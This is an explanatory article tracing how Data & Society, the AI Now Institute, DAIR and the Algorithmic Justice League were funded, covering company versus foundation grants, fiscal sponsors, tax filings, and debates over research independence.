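# How Data &amp; Society, AI Now, DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League were funded

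## The four organizations and how their money can be traced

Data & Society, the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and the Algorithmic Justice League (AJL) are US organizations, started between 2013 and 2021, that study the social harms of data and artificial intelligence. They depend on gifts and grants. Because much of their work criticizes large technology companies, it matters whether those companies also fund it. Company money means a gift or grant from a business whose products or industry the recipient studies, and foundation money means a grant from a charitable foundation, whatever the source of its wealth. Data & Society began with a gift from Microsoft, AI Now with a mix of company and foundation money, and DAIR with foundation grants. The largest traceable grants to AJL also come from foundations.

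### Founders and founding dates

danah boyd, who spells her name in lower case, founded Data & Society in New York in 2013, the year that the Personal Democracy Forum's *danah boyd* profile gives. She worked at the time as a researcher at Microsoft, a post that Inside Philanthropy's *A New Think Tank on Data and Society* still gave her in January 2015. The institute's public work began in 2014, when Data & Society announced its first twelve fellows, among them a librarian, an artist, a journalist and a senior attorney at Microsoft. boyd was president of the board until 2022, according to Data & Society's *danah boyd* page. The institute has run research programs on labor, health, race and disinformation, and Data & Society's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes it as an "independent nonprofit research and policy organization".

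AI Now grew out of a symposium in 2016. The institute opened at New York University on November 15, 2017, according to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*. Its founders, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, joined the university's engineering faculty while Crawford was a principal researcher at Microsoft and Whittaker led Google's Open Research Group. At the launch they proposed to study civil rights, labor, biased data, and safety and infrastructure. The institute now describes its subject as commercial surveillance and the concentration of power in a few companies.

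Joy Buolamwini founded AJL, which has campaigned since 2016, according to Code for Science & Society's *Algorithmic Justice League and Code for Science and Society Announce Fiscal Sponsorship*. She was then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, whose *Algorithmic Justice League* page still lists AJL as her project. AJL combines research, art and advocacy. Its central idea is the "coded gaze", Buolamwini's name for the bias that software can bring to decisions about jobs, loans and prison terms.

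DAIR is the youngest of the four. Timnit Gebru launched it on December 2, 2021, a year after losing her job at Google, where she had co-led the Ethical AI team. In *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute On Anniversary of Ouster* (2021), DAIR promised research that starts from the needs of communities and stays free of the influence of large technology companies. Unlike boyd, Crawford and Whittaker, Gebru had already left the industry when she started her institute. The funding records described below would not reveal a founder's salary, which is separate from an institute's income.

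### What a grant allows

General operating support is a grant that the recipient may spend on any of its work, including salaries and rent. The Ford Foundation, which has given to all four organizations, calls this core support. With a restricted grant, the donor limits the money to a stated purpose, a stated period or both.

AI Now received both a general grant and a restricted one in 2017. The MacArthur Foundation's *New York University* page lists $1.5 million in general support over four years and three months. That October, the Ford Foundation's *For the AI Now Institute to establish a Civil Rights Program Associate* grant provided $250,000 for a single post. AI Now could move MacArthur's money between topics such as labor and biased data, but it had to spend Ford's on civil rights. Some restricted grants are narrower. The Sloan Foundation's 2014 *Data & Society Research Institute* entry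 covers one workshop on the ethics of big data, and the MacArthur Foundation's *YarnLabs* page lists $25,000 for the AJL team to attend the 2020 Sundance premiere of *Coded Bias*, a documentary about its work.

Donors use these labels loosely. When DAIR began, the MacArthur Foundation gave it flexible support for "all aspects of its operations", which is general operating support. But the Ford Foundation's 2019 grant, *Core support for AI Now Institute's Policy Research Program*, paid for one program. Ford's 2025 grant to DAIR, *Core support for the Huniki Federation initiative*, provided $1 million for a cooperative of African language-technology startups. Counting the two Ford grants as unrestricted money would overstate how freely AI Now and DAIR could spend, so a grant's purpose line is a better guide than its label.

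### Who legally holds the money

A US charity with 501(c)(3) tax status can take tax-deductible gifts directly. A new project often lacks that status and works through a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives and administers grants for it. The donor makes the grant to the sponsor and names the project. The sponsor enters the money in its own accounts, usually keeps a percentage for its services, and pays the project's staff and bills. On the *Donate* page of Code for Science & Society, a fiscal sponsor, the donor picks a project from a menu, but the gift goes to Code for Science & Society, and the page lists only the sponsor's tax number. At NumFOCUS, another sponsor of technology projects, sponsored projects "formally become part of" the organization. A university plays much the same role for an institute on its campus.

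Only Data & Society has had a charity of its own from the start.

| Organization | Legal body that held its money | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Data & Society | Data & Society Research Institute, Inc. (own charity) | 2013 to present |
| AI Now | New York University | 2016 to 2022 |
| | Aspiration | 2022 to 2025 |
| | AI Now Institute Inc (own 501(c)(3)) | 2025 to present |
| DAIR | Code for Science & Society | from December 2021 |
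| | Probably its own legal body | from 2025 |
| AJL | YarnLabs | by 2019, to 2020 |
| | New Venture Fund | from 2020 |
| | Code for Science & Society | by 2023 |

AI Now took several months to move from a fiscal sponsor to its own charity. Holdings' *Ai Now Institute Inc*, a profile that draws on the tax authority's register, dates the new charity's tax exemption to June 2025. In November 2025, AI Now still named Aspiration, a San Francisco charity, as its fiscal sponsor on its website. The site now describes AI Now as an independent 501(c)(3).

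DAIR's legal status is less certain. Code for Science & Society's *The Distributed AI Research Institute joins CS&S* announced the sponsorship on the day DAIR launched. But the MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* page shows a 2025 grant of $800,000 to DAIR under its own name, with an address in Oakland, California, and the Ford Foundation also named DAIR as a grantee that year. Both foundations had previously listed sponsored projects under the sponsor's name, so DAIR has probably incorporated. The date of any handover is unclear, because Code for Science & Society's *Projects* page still listed DAIR as a current project in November 2025.

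### Why a search by name misses grants

Most foundations list a grant under the organization that legally receives it. The Ford Foundation's November 2025 grant of $367,500, *General support for research on diagnosing the harms of unaccountable and concentrated power*, lists AI Now as the grantee. Ford's earlier grants for AI Now went to other organizations. New York University received two grants of $250,000 each, and Aspiration received $170,000 in 2022 under *Core support for the AI Now Institute/Cadence Project Committee's research*. Ford approved a further $575,000 in 2023 and 2024. The five grants total about $1.6 million, but a search for AI Now in the grantee field would find less than a quarter of that.

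The same thing happens at other foundations. MacArthur lists its $1.5 million for AI Now among the university's grants for photography workshops, school research and prison job searches, and lists its 2025 grant to AI Now on its *Aspiration* page. The Rockefeller Foundation filed its grant for DAIR under Code for Science & Society and gave the institute's full name in the description, so a search for "DAIR" doesn't find the grant there either.

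AJL's funding is the hardest to trace because its sponsor changed twice. In April 2020 the Ford Foundation gave YarnLabs $121,330 for "Core support for the Algorithmic Justice League to conduct research". Four months later it approved $78,670 for New Venture Fund, with the same grant description. The two sums add up to exactly $200,000, which suggests that Ford split one grant when AJL moved from one sponsor to the other. Someone who knew only of YarnLabs would miss about two fifths of the money. The McGovern Foundation's *Our Grants* database avoids this problem by listing the grantee and the fiscal sponsor in separate columns.

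### What each public record contains

Funders' grant databases are the most useful source. A typical entry gives the amount, the approval date, the period and a line on the purpose. It does not include the grant agreement, so a reader cannot tell what the recipient promised in return or which side proposed the topic. Some entries are puzzling. In February 2025, for example, the Ford Foundation recorded a two-year grant of $0 to Aspiration for AI Now, with no explanation. Grants from pooled funds, which combine money from several foundations, cannot be traced to individual donors. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* reported $500,000 for AI Now from one such fund in May 2026, and nobody outside the fund can say how much of that came from Ford.

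US charities file a public tax return, Form 990, every year. ProPublica's *Data & Society Research Institute* page reproduces data from twelve years of these returns. In the year to May 2025, the institute took in $6.6 million, 98.9 percent of it from contributions, and paid its executive director $209,102. The return also lists the board members, but it gives contributions as a single total. Charities report their large donors to the tax authority but can omit their names from the public copy, so readers can't use it to tell Microsoft's gift from a foundation's grant.

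The Form 990 has been of little help for the other three organizations. AI Now's early income is not shown separately in the accounts of the large university that received it. Code for Science & Society files one return for all its projects, and its *A Commitment to Service* counts nearly twenty of them over eight years. AI Now's new charity had no return in the data Holdings published.

Private foundations file a different return, the 990-PF, which lists the grants they made, so researchers can use it to check the databases. Companies that give directly from their own budgets file no equivalent public list. Direct company giving is therefore harder to trace than foundation giving, and a company's absence from the public record is only weak evidence that it gave nothing.

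Data & Society's *Financial Statements* (2026) contain an independent auditor's report and statements of the institute's financial position, activities and expenses. Under US accounting rules, such statements separate assets with donor restrictions from those without. Time limits count as restrictions, so even general support for future years can be classed as restricted. Notes to the accounts may disclose that a few donors supplied much of the income, usually without naming them.

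The last source is the organizations' own donor lists, which can name companies and individuals that appear nowhere else but are voluntary and often incomplete. DAIR's launch announcement named four funders: Ford, MacArthur, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundations. DAIR's *How we are supported* page adds Rockefeller as a founding donor but gives no amounts. AI Now's website lists current supporters, so a donor can drop off the page when its grant ends.

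### Three meanings of independence

Data & Society, AI Now and DAIR all call themselves independent, but the word can mean that an organization chooses its own topics, that it publishes whatever it finds, or that it could survive losing a donor.

Grant terms are the best public evidence of how topics were chosen, but they don't always show who proposed a topic. Ford's grant for a civil rights post had to be spent on that post, but AI Now may well have suggested it. AI Now says that its funding today is generally "not earmarked to specific projects" and that no funder may dictate its research areas or influence its findings.

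Funding records contain almost no evidence of researchers' freedom to publish, which tends to become visible only when it is restricted. SiliconANGLE's *AI researcher Timnit Gebru launches Distributed AI Research Institute* (2021) reported that Google fired Gebru after managers asked her to retract a paper on the dangers of large language models. An employer has more direct power over an employee than a donor has over a grantee, but Gebru drew a lesson about money from the experience and said she wanted an institution with "a different set of incentive structures".

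Whether an organization can survive losing a donor depends on its reserves and on how many other donors it has. Data & Society's income fell from $6.2 million to $3.3 million in the year to May 2022, according to its tax returns on ProPublica, and the institute covered a deficit of nearly $2 million from its assets. The institute may not have lost a donor, since charities often record a multi-year grant in full in its first year. By May 2025 it had net assets of $10 million, about eighteen months of spending, though donors may have restricted part of that. A large grant for general operating support lets an organization choose its own topics, but the organization can still be in trouble when the grant ends.

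People who disagree about company money tend to mean different things by independence. Those who accept it argue that safeguards, such as public disclosure and written rules on which gifts to take, can keep donors from influencing research topics and findings. Those who refuse it, as AI Now does today, hold that an organization cannot credibly examine an industry that funds it. A third view is that foundation money also creates dependence, because an organization with a few large grants has to keep a few foundations interested.

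## Data & Society and AI Now: starting with company money

Microsoft provided the initial funding for Data & Society and supported the 2016 symposium that AI Now grew out of. Neither organization takes Microsoft's money today. Data & Society reviews each prospective donor, while AI Now accepts no money from companies.

### Microsoft's founding gift

The only 2013 entries in Data & Society's published donor list are Microsoft Research, where danah boyd worked, and Microsoft Corporation, for a grant that ran from 2013 to 2015. In December 2013, Boing Boing's *NYC think-tank devoted to critical analysis of Big Data seeks fellows* called the new institute "well-funded" and shared its first call for fellows.

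The size of the gift does not appear to be public. Data & Society's 2023 *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance* acknowledged "a generous gift from Microsoft" without giving a figure, and the donor list shows names and years but no amounts. ProPublica puts the institute's total income at $1,368,038 for the year to May 2014, nearly all of it contributions. This is a poor guide to the size of Microsoft's gift, because that year included five months of 2014, when other donors had begun to give, and the institute may have recorded Microsoft's multi-year grant all at once or in parts.

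By May 2014 the institute had spent only $210,571 of its first year's money, including $36,413 on salaries, and still had net assets of $1,157,467. That was enough to cover almost eight months of the next year's spending, so the staff could hire and apply for grants without immediately needing a second donor.

### The donors of 2014

Other donors soon followed, and income rose to $3,415,581 in the year to May 2015. The MacArthur Foundation made two large grants in 2014 and the Ford Foundation made two smaller ones. The National Science Foundation, a US government agency, made a research award, which is listed in the grants database Grantome.

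| Funder | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacArthur Foundation | $875,000 | 3 years 6 months from 2014 | Privacy and trust in "Connected Learning", an approach to education |
| MacArthur Foundation | $400,000 | 2 years 4 months from 2014 | Law, economics and culture of software that replaces human judgment |
| National Science Foundation | $299,840 | April 2014 to September 2016 | A council on the ethics of big data |
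| Ford Foundation | $50,000 | August 2014 to July 2015 | Joint work by civil rights leaders, technologists and researchers |
| Ford Foundation | $100,000 | December 2014 to November 2015 | The same |

The 2014 list also names the Sloan, Gates, Knight, Open Society and Robert Wood Johnson foundations, the Media Democracy Fund, and Luminate, a philanthropy founded by eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. Microsoft appears again, along with two other companies or company programs, Samsung Accelerator and IST Research.

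The five grants in the table total $1.72 million. Data & Society received $4.78 million in contributions over its first two fiscal years, so most of the money came from other donors, including Microsoft. The list does not show how much each of them gave.

All five grants were restricted, including Data & Society's largest known early grant, which supported MacArthur's own education program. It paid for work on a policy environment favorable to Connected Learning, an approach that MacArthur says "has emerged from MacArthur's grantmaking". MacArthur already knew boyd, whose doctoral research had been part of the foundation's initiative on new media and learning, according to Inside Philanthropy. Ford gave another $180,000 in October 2015 for the same civil rights collaboration. MacArthur first gave general operating support in 2016, awarding $400,000 over two years.

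Microsoft's founding gift probably came with looser terms than these, because the new institute had few projects a donor could attach conditions to. No outsider can confirm this without the gift agreement.

### Microsoft's exit and the gift acceptance policy

Microsoft appears on the donor list again in 2016 and 2017. It made its last grant in 2017, and Data & Society did not say why the funding ended in its statement. The institute's income was $4.8 million in the year to May 2017, $7.2 million in the next year and $6.9 million in the year to May 2019, the first accounting year to begin after Microsoft's last grant. MacArthur's general support rose from $200,000 a year in 2016 to $300,000 a year in 2018. By then Data & Society could evidently manage without Microsoft, although the figures do not show how much the company had been giving.

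The published safeguards were general promises while Microsoft was still a donor or had only just stopped being one. In its *Annual Report 2017–2018*, Data & Society promised to refuse funding that would impair its ability to work "free of external interference". The next report, covering June 2018 to December 2019, added that Data & Society chose its projects, methods and publications based on its own "analysis of the issues at hand". Neither passage specified who would judge a gift or what criteria they would use.

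The institute's gift acceptance policy, its written rules for deciding which donations to take or refuse, followed in January 2020. Under the policy, the institute considers each potential donor's ethics and values, the other groups the donor supports, its visible commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion, and the conditions it wants to attach. The institute refuses donors whose reputation or actions "clearly run counter to our values". It also refuses those who might cast doubt on its independence "through perceived influence over our work", which is a stricter test because a donor can fail it without having influenced anything.

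The policy came at least two years after Microsoft's last grant, so Microsoft's grants can't be used to judge whether the policy works. The founding gift might well have failed the test of perceived influence, because Microsoft was the only donor listed that year and employed the founder.

Data & Society can still accept companies as donors, and its 2024 donor list includes the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab, a university laboratory that carries IBM's name. Outsiders can do little to check these decisions, because the institute's statement does not name the donors it has turned away. Data & Society must know who its donors are, but it allows them to stay anonymous to the public. The 2022 list has an entry that reads only "Anonymous", so readers cannot tell whether that donor was a foundation, a person or a company.

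### boyd's two roles

After Microsoft's grants ended, the institute still had a personal connection to the company through boyd, who had worked at Microsoft Research since 2009 and kept that job while she chaired the institute's board. She was president until August 2022 and a director until March 2023. The tax returns show no pay for her from the institute in any year from 2015 to 2023. The board's only listed members in 2015 were boyd, Anil Dash and John Palfrey.

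For about five years after its last grant, then, Microsoft was paying the president of the institute's board while the institute studied the company. A gift acceptance policy does not cover this kind of tie, because the salary goes to a person rather than to the institute. The institute did not pay her, which counts in her favor because she had no income there to protect, but it also means that her living came from Microsoft.

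The main safeguard was disclosure. boyd's profile on the Data & Society site gave both positions in its first line, and the 2023 statement mentioned her Microsoft job in its answer about the company. No public record shows that Microsoft used the connection to influence the institute's research. After she left the board, Tech Policy Press described her as an advisor to Data & Society and a researcher at Microsoft.

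### Who paid for AI Now

Companies supported AI Now's first symposium, which took place in New York on July 7, 2016, as one of four White House workshops on AI. The White House and New York University's Information Law Institute hosted it "with support from Google Open Research and Microsoft Research", according to Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016).

The two companies employed the symposium's co-chairs. NYU Law's *NYU's Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium on implications* (2016) named the co-chairs as Crawford and Whittaker, who later founded AI Now. Microsoft's *Recap* (2016) said the company was honored to have Crawford "represent Microsoft" at the event. The companies' support may have been money, staff time or both. The AI Now Institute's later account credits the White House offices and the university institute but leaves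 out the two companies.

By 2017, AI Now was naming different backers. On its *2017 Symposium* page, it thanks the MacArthur Foundation, the MIT Media Lab and a pooled fund that supports work on AI ethics and governance. In October, the AI Now Institute (2017) credited MacArthur with supporting its annual report.

The pooled fund was the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, worth $27 million. Its founders included the Omidyar Network, the Knight Foundation and Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, according to MIT Media Lab's *AI for the public interest fund to explore bias in criminal justice*. In July 2017, Data & Society (2017) announced that it and AI Now were among the nine recipients of the first round, which totaled $7.6 million. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab together received $5.9 million, according to MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance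 of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects*. That left $1.7 million for the other seven, an average of about $240,000 each. AI Now's share is not public.

The institute opened that November with $1.5 million from MacArthur in general support and $250,000 from Ford for a civil rights post, which ran from January 2018 to August 2020. Ford added $250,000 for policy research in August 2019. Both founders still worked for technology companies, and the advisory board included Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, according to a Quartz article reproduced on downes.ca.

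The fullest list of AI Now's past donors is second-hand. *AI Now Institute*, a profile on InfluenceWatch, a site that tracks advocacy groups, names eight former funders, including Microsoft Research and DeepMind, and cites AI Now's own website as of June 2024. The profile has errors, including a founding date of 2007, which is ten years too early. But AI Now would have had little reason to invent company donors, and other records support several of the names.

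| Donor | Public evidence | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Google Open Research | Support for the 2016 symposium | Not public |
| Microsoft Research | Support for the 2016 symposium; on the list of past donors | Not public |
| DeepMind | On the list of past donors, without a date | Not public |
| MacArthur Foundation | General support, 2017 | $1.5 million |
| Ford Foundation | Two grants through the university, 2017 and 2019 | $500,000 |
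| Ethics and Governance of AI Fund | Grant in 2017 | Not public |
| Luminate | Current donor in June 2024; earlier grant uncertain | $1.5 million reported |
| Pivotal Ventures, Sloan, Robert Wood Johnson, Minderoo | On the list of past donors, without dates | Not public |

The Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory of projects, lists a $1.5 million grant from Luminate twice, both times dated January 1, 2017, more than ten months before the institute opened. The amount matches MacArthur's grant of the same year, so the entries may result from confusion between the two funders. Without a record from Luminate itself, the $1.5 million should be left out of any total.

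Every confirmed amount in AI Now's early funding came from a foundation. Companies also contributed, but the records do not show whether they paid for much of the work or for little more than an event.

### The case for company money under safeguards

Data & Society's policy permits company gifts, and its 2023 statement explains why. The institute relies on donations "from a range of donors" and acknowledges "the risks inherent to this model", including that a donor might compromise the integrity and independence of the research, and that the institute might lack the means of "executing the work effectively". An institute that protects its independence by refusing too much money may produce very little research.

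If all donors bring some risk, it makes sense to ask what a particular donor wants and what conditions come with the gift. A company that gives unconditionally may leave researchers freer than a foundation that pays for work on its own program. The 2014 grants partly support this argument, as does Data & Society's later history. It used Microsoft's gift to get started, attracted other donors within months and had parted with the company by the end of 2017.

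AI Now's early publications are better evidence because they show what researchers with company ties were willing to publish. The *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017) called on public agencies in fields such as criminal justice and health care to stop using "black box" AI, including systems licensed from outside vendors. Crawford and Whittaker, both co-authors, listed their Microsoft and Google affiliations on the first page.

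The next report was more critical, though both founders still held their company jobs. In *AI Now Report 2018*, Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues (2018) wrote that internal governance at most technology companies was failing to ensure accountability. They discussed Google's work on a military drone surveillance program and the Microsoft employees who wanted their company to end its contracts with US immigration enforcement. They also asked for strict regulation of facial recognition and urged technology companies to protect whistleblowers.

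This is good evidence against the view that a donor or employer simply prevents criticism, but weaker evidence against subtler effects, such as researchers never proposing certain topics. Because the reports concern authors who drew company salaries, they are also only indirect evidence of what a company's gift to an institute would do.

### AI Now's refusal of corporate donors

AI Now has taken no money from corporate donors since mid-2022, when it left New York University. In a brief explanation, the institute describes technology companies as "the tech industry we aim to hold accountable" and as businesses "whose practices and products our work is dedicated to examining". It also affirms its support for independent, peer-reviewed research and for the "intellectual freedom and integrity" of its scholars. The explanation does not mention a dispute with a company donor.

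The rule also suits AI Now's shift toward policy work. Its leaders advised the US Federal Trade Commission from 2021, and the institute now describes its work as policy research to find opportunities to change the law. In 2023 it called for tighter regulation of Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. A group that lobbies for rules on named companies has more to lose from accepting their money than one that studies them without taking sides. When MacArthur gave Data & Society general support in 2016, it praised the institute for promoting informed debate "instead of taking a particular position". This difference probably explains part of why the two organizations' policies on company money differ, although neither has said so.

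AI Now does not concede that its earlier company money did any harm. It says that no funder dictates its findings, "past or present, corporate, foundation-based, or educational", which is close to Data & Society's defense. If that is true, AI Now could take company money today without harming its research, and its rule against company money must mainly protect its credibility with outsiders. If company money does affect research in ways that researchers fail to notice, the rule also protects the research, but the assurance about past funders becomes less convincing.

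### Screening donors or excluding companies

AI Now's rule is easier to check. A single company on its list of supporters would show a breach, whereas a company on Data & Society's list might have passed a careful or a lenient review. Excluding companies also spares staff from judging a generous donor when they need the money. Data & Society's process depends on that judgment, but it can catch problems that a rule about companies would miss, such as a foundation that attaches unacceptable conditions.

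It can still be unclear which donors count as corporate. AI Now's supporters in June 2024 included the Omidyar Network and Luminate, which both draw on a fortune from eBay, and the rule does not exclude them. It is unclear whether the rule would exclude a university laboratory with IBM's name on it. Neither published policy covers people who work for a technology company while leading or overseeing the institute, as boyd, Crawford and Whittaker all did.

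Data & Society discloses more about its past funding than AI Now does. Its list of funders goes back to 2013 and shows Microsoft in every year in which a new grant began. AI Now's website named former donors in 2024, if InfluenceWatch copied it correctly, but its funding page now has a heading only for current supporters.

AI Now gave up company money after five years of foundation support, and Ford renewed its support that same year. Data & Society recorded two donors in 2013, neither of them a foundation, and would have had to turn down both under AI Now's rule.

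## DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League: relying on foundations

Foundations had already committed most or all of DAIR's $3.7 million when Timnit Gebru announced the institute in December 2021, so it did not need company money to start. AJL started with much less. Its first known grant came from the Ford Foundation in 2019, about three years after its campaigning began. Gebru has argued publicly that research on the harms of AI should not depend on technology companies, but AJL does not appear to have stated a position on this.

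### Gebru's departure from Google

Google hired Gebru in 2018. Two years later, she and several colleagues wrote a paper on large language models, which learn to produce text from huge collections of writing. They argued that companies were building ever larger models without enough thought for bias and energy use. Google asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it, according to TIME's *Why Timnit Gebru Isn’t Waiting for Big Tech to Fix AI's Problems* (2022). Gebru agreed to remove the names only if the company explained its objections and identified who had raised them. Otherwise, she wrote, she would resign after settling remaining matters with her team.

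On December 2, 2020, Google rejected Gebru's conditions and ended her employment immediately, citing an email in which she had accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices". Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. Google also said the paper ignored the company's own work on reducing bias and energy use. Two months later, Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led the Ethical AI team with Gebru and co-written the paper, according to Bloomberg's *Timnit Gebru’s New Research Group Wants to Free AI*.

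### Who gave the $3.7 million

The first accounts of DAIR's funding disagree about the number of donors. In its launch release, DAIR named four funders and gave no total. Its fiscal sponsor, Code for Science & Society, named the same four. The Washington Post's *Google fired its star AI researcher one year ago* (2021), published the same day, reported $3.7 million from five funders, adding the Rockefeller Foundation to those four.

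The Rockefeller Foundation did not announce its support until March 28, 2022, in *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022), which gave the amount as "nearly $200,000". Rockefeller had most likely promised the money by December but was not ready to announce it, which would explain why DAIR left the foundation out of its release while reporters included it. The $3.7 million therefore probably includes Rockefeller's grant.

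The foundations' databases list the two largest known shares of DAIR's funding under its sponsor, Code for Science and Society. The Ford Foundation's *Core support to the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* (2021) provided $1 million, and the MacArthur Foundation's *Code for Science and Society* page lists another $1 million.

| Funder | Amount | Period or date |
|---|---|---|
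| Ford Foundation | $1,000,000 | October 2021 to March 2024 |
| MacArthur Foundation | $1,000,000 | Two years from 2021 |
| Rockefeller Foundation | Nearly $200,000 | Announced March 2022 |
| Kapor Center and Open Society Foundations together | About $1.5 million, by subtraction | Not known |
| Total | $3.7 million | |

It is unclear how the Kapor Center and Open Society divided the last $1.5 million. Some of the Kapor money appears in the tax data of the Mitchell Kapor Foundation, which has the same chief executive as the Kapor Center. Granted AI's *Mitchell Kapor Foundation*, a profile built from those data, lists $333,000 for DAIR in 2022. That is about a third of $1 million, so it may have been one installment of a three-year pledge, which would leave about $500,000 for Open Society, but this is a guess based on a single payment. The 2023 entry combines DAIR, an AJL fellowship program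 and other work in one figure of $983,000, so it doesn't show how much DAIR received.

DAIR could spend most of its early money as it liked. MacArthur's grant was flexible, and the stated purpose of Ford's was the institute's whole mission rather than a single project. In an interview for *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI*, in Communications of the ACM, Gebru said that most of the grants were unrestricted and "based on our vision", but that she did not know how long this would last.

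### The grants that followed

Ford and MacArthur's support for DAIR lasted at least until 2025. A Ford grant with the same name as the first provided $1.1 million from October 2023, six months before the first ran out. MacArthur added $450,000 for eleven months in 2023 and then $800,000 in 2025, which it describes as general operating support. Including Ford's $1 million for the African language-technology cooperative, the two foundations have given DAIR $5.35 million under their own names. Both committed new money after DAIR had spent years criticizing the technology industry, so there is no sign that its work discouraged them.

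The Rockefeller Foundation probably gave DAIR a second grant. Its *Code for Science & Society* (2023) entry records $500,000 for research that uses AI and satellite images to study the lasting effects of apartheid in South Africa. The entry does not name DAIR, but Raesetje Sefala, the institute's first research fellow, was already using satellite images to study this subject when DAIR launched. If the money did go to DAIR, the researchers had chosen the topic about eighteen months before Rockefeller funded it, so the grant's restriction to that topic may reflect their idea rather than the foundation's.

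### Gebru's case for independent institutes

Gebru's argument starts with control over publication. At a conference shortly before the launch, she said that a company can block research that reflects badly on it, and that the remaining papers "end up being more like propaganda" (Brown, *Ex-Google researcher*). The point holds even if every published paper is accurate, because a reader who sees ten favorable findings cannot tell whether the company also kept back ten unfavorable ones.

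She also argues that companies shape which questions researchers ask. She told Bloomberg that AI funding has two aims: to make large corporations as much money as possible and to "kill more people more efficiently". This is too sweeping, since the National Science Foundation paid for Data & Society's council on the ethics of big data. But DAIR's early projects include work that a technology company would have little reason to fund. Sefala's main innovation was a method for building a dataset of South African neighborhoods, which Gebru said was very hard to publish in computer science. Another fellow, Milagros Miceli, studied people in Argentina and Bulgaria who label data for AI systems. The workers in Bulgaria included Syrian refugees who received their instructions in English, though most of them spoke Arabic.

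This second argument is stronger because it does not depend on censorship. A company can let its researchers publish freely and still influence the field by funding some subjects and not others. AI Now's critical reports do not rule out this kind of influence.

Gebru does not see universities as a solution. She told the conference that academic researchers face gatekeeping, harassment and a reward system that discourages long-term work. Technology companies also pay for much academic research on AI, and she cited *The Grey Hoodie Project*, in which Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared this funding with the tobacco industry's support for research on smoking. The comparison is a reason for suspicion, but similar methods in the two industries do not prove that the money distorted any particular finding.

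The best-known counterexample is *Gender Shades*, an influential study of facial analysis software from companies including Microsoft and IBM. Microsoft was paying Gebru as a researcher in 2017, when she worked on the study with Joy Buolamwini. *Gender Shades* found that the software was far less accurate for people with darker skin, especially Black women. Microsoft and IBM both updated their data afterward, according to TIME.

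Gebru said that researchers who survive inside a company may be the ones who are not "poking" at something it finds very important, which could explain both episodes. Facial analysis was a small part of Microsoft's business, whereas Google's search engine already used a large language model. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on two cases, and both involve an employer. A donor's main power is instead to decline to renew a grant that pays the staff's salaries.

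Gebru acknowledged from the start that foundations carry that risk too. In a Guardian article in December 2021, she wrote that the technology leaders who push out people like her also "control big philanthropy" and the government's agenda for AI research. If she antagonized a potential funder, her colleagues' jobs would be at stake as well as her own. Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR, an AI ethics group*, which quoted the article, reported that she wanted dedicated government funding for independent AI research. She exempted her existing donors, telling The Washington Post that she meant "not these, but others".

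Gebru argued that foundations could pay for work that companies would block or ignore, but that an institute should not have to rely on them permanently. She never claimed that foundation money would make DAIR independent. She has not softened her view of company money. In *Timnit Gebru*, a 2026 interview in Scientific American, she said that research incentives must be separate from corporations and the military, and that "the funding needs to come from a different place".

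### The consulting income

Gebru wanted DAIR to earn money of its own. She told Bloomberg that she did not want to depend largely on two-year grants, which could stop if she kept criticizing powerful people in technology. She planned to sell advice on AI ethics to other organizations. When Communications of the ACM later asked her about algorithm audits as a possible service, she said that DAIR was exploring several options but had no "concrete plans".

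By mid-2025 the income was still negligible. DAIR's tax return for the year to June 2025, republished by Siviq, a website that collects charities' returns, shows $7,108,750 in contributions and $2,396 in revenue from the institute's programs. The program revenue would have paid for about half a day of DAIR's spending that year. DAIR may have earned consulting fees before July 2024, but they would have gone into its sponsor's accounts, where outsiders cannot see them.

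The plan also had a problem that Gebru does not seem to have addressed in public. Technology companies are among the organizations that most need advice on AI ethics and are best able to pay for it, but selling services to them would have replaced DAIR's possible dependence on foundations with dependence on company fees. According to the tax return, DAIR provided events, reports and other services to tax-exempt organizations with similar aims. Working with these clients avoids that conflict, but they tend to have less to spend.

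DAIR has savings instead. Its tax return shows that it is now a separate charity, formed in March 2024. At the end of June 2025 it had net assets of $5.4 million, enough for more than three years of spending at that year's rate. Data & Society had enough for about eighteen months at nearly the same date. Donors had placed no restrictions on $4.5 million of DAIR's assets, so it could lose a major funder and carry on for some time. The savings may not last as long as these figures suggest, because DAIR was still leaving its sponsor that year and some of its costs may have been recorded in the sponsor's accounts.

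The source of these savings is mostly unknown. MacArthur's $800,000 and Ford's $1 million for the language-technology cooperative are the only named grants to the new charity in 2025. Even if both fell within the accounting year, they would leave $5.3 million unexplained. Some of it may be unspent money that Code for Science & Society handed over, in which case the return counts older grants a second time.

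DAIR's rules also make it hard for a donor to take control of the board, because they give Gebru, the institute's founder, a great deal of power. She may appoint up to four directors, and nobody can change that right without her written consent. In 2025 the board consisted of Gebru and two scholars who had advised DAIR since its launch, Safiya Noble and Ciira wa Maina.

### AJL's first years at MIT

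Much less is known about how AJL was funded. It grew out of an art project Buolamwini did at the MIT Media Lab. The Rockefeller Foundation's *The Coded Gaze* recounts that she built a mirror to show another person's face over her own, but the software could not detect her until she put on a white mask.

There are no known grants to AJL from 2016 to 2018. Its costs were probably low, since it was a student's project and could use the Media Lab's facilities. The lab has long raised much of its budget from member companies, and in 2017 it also received money from the pooled fund that supported AI Now. Money from either source could have reached AJL indirectly, but there is no evidence that it did.

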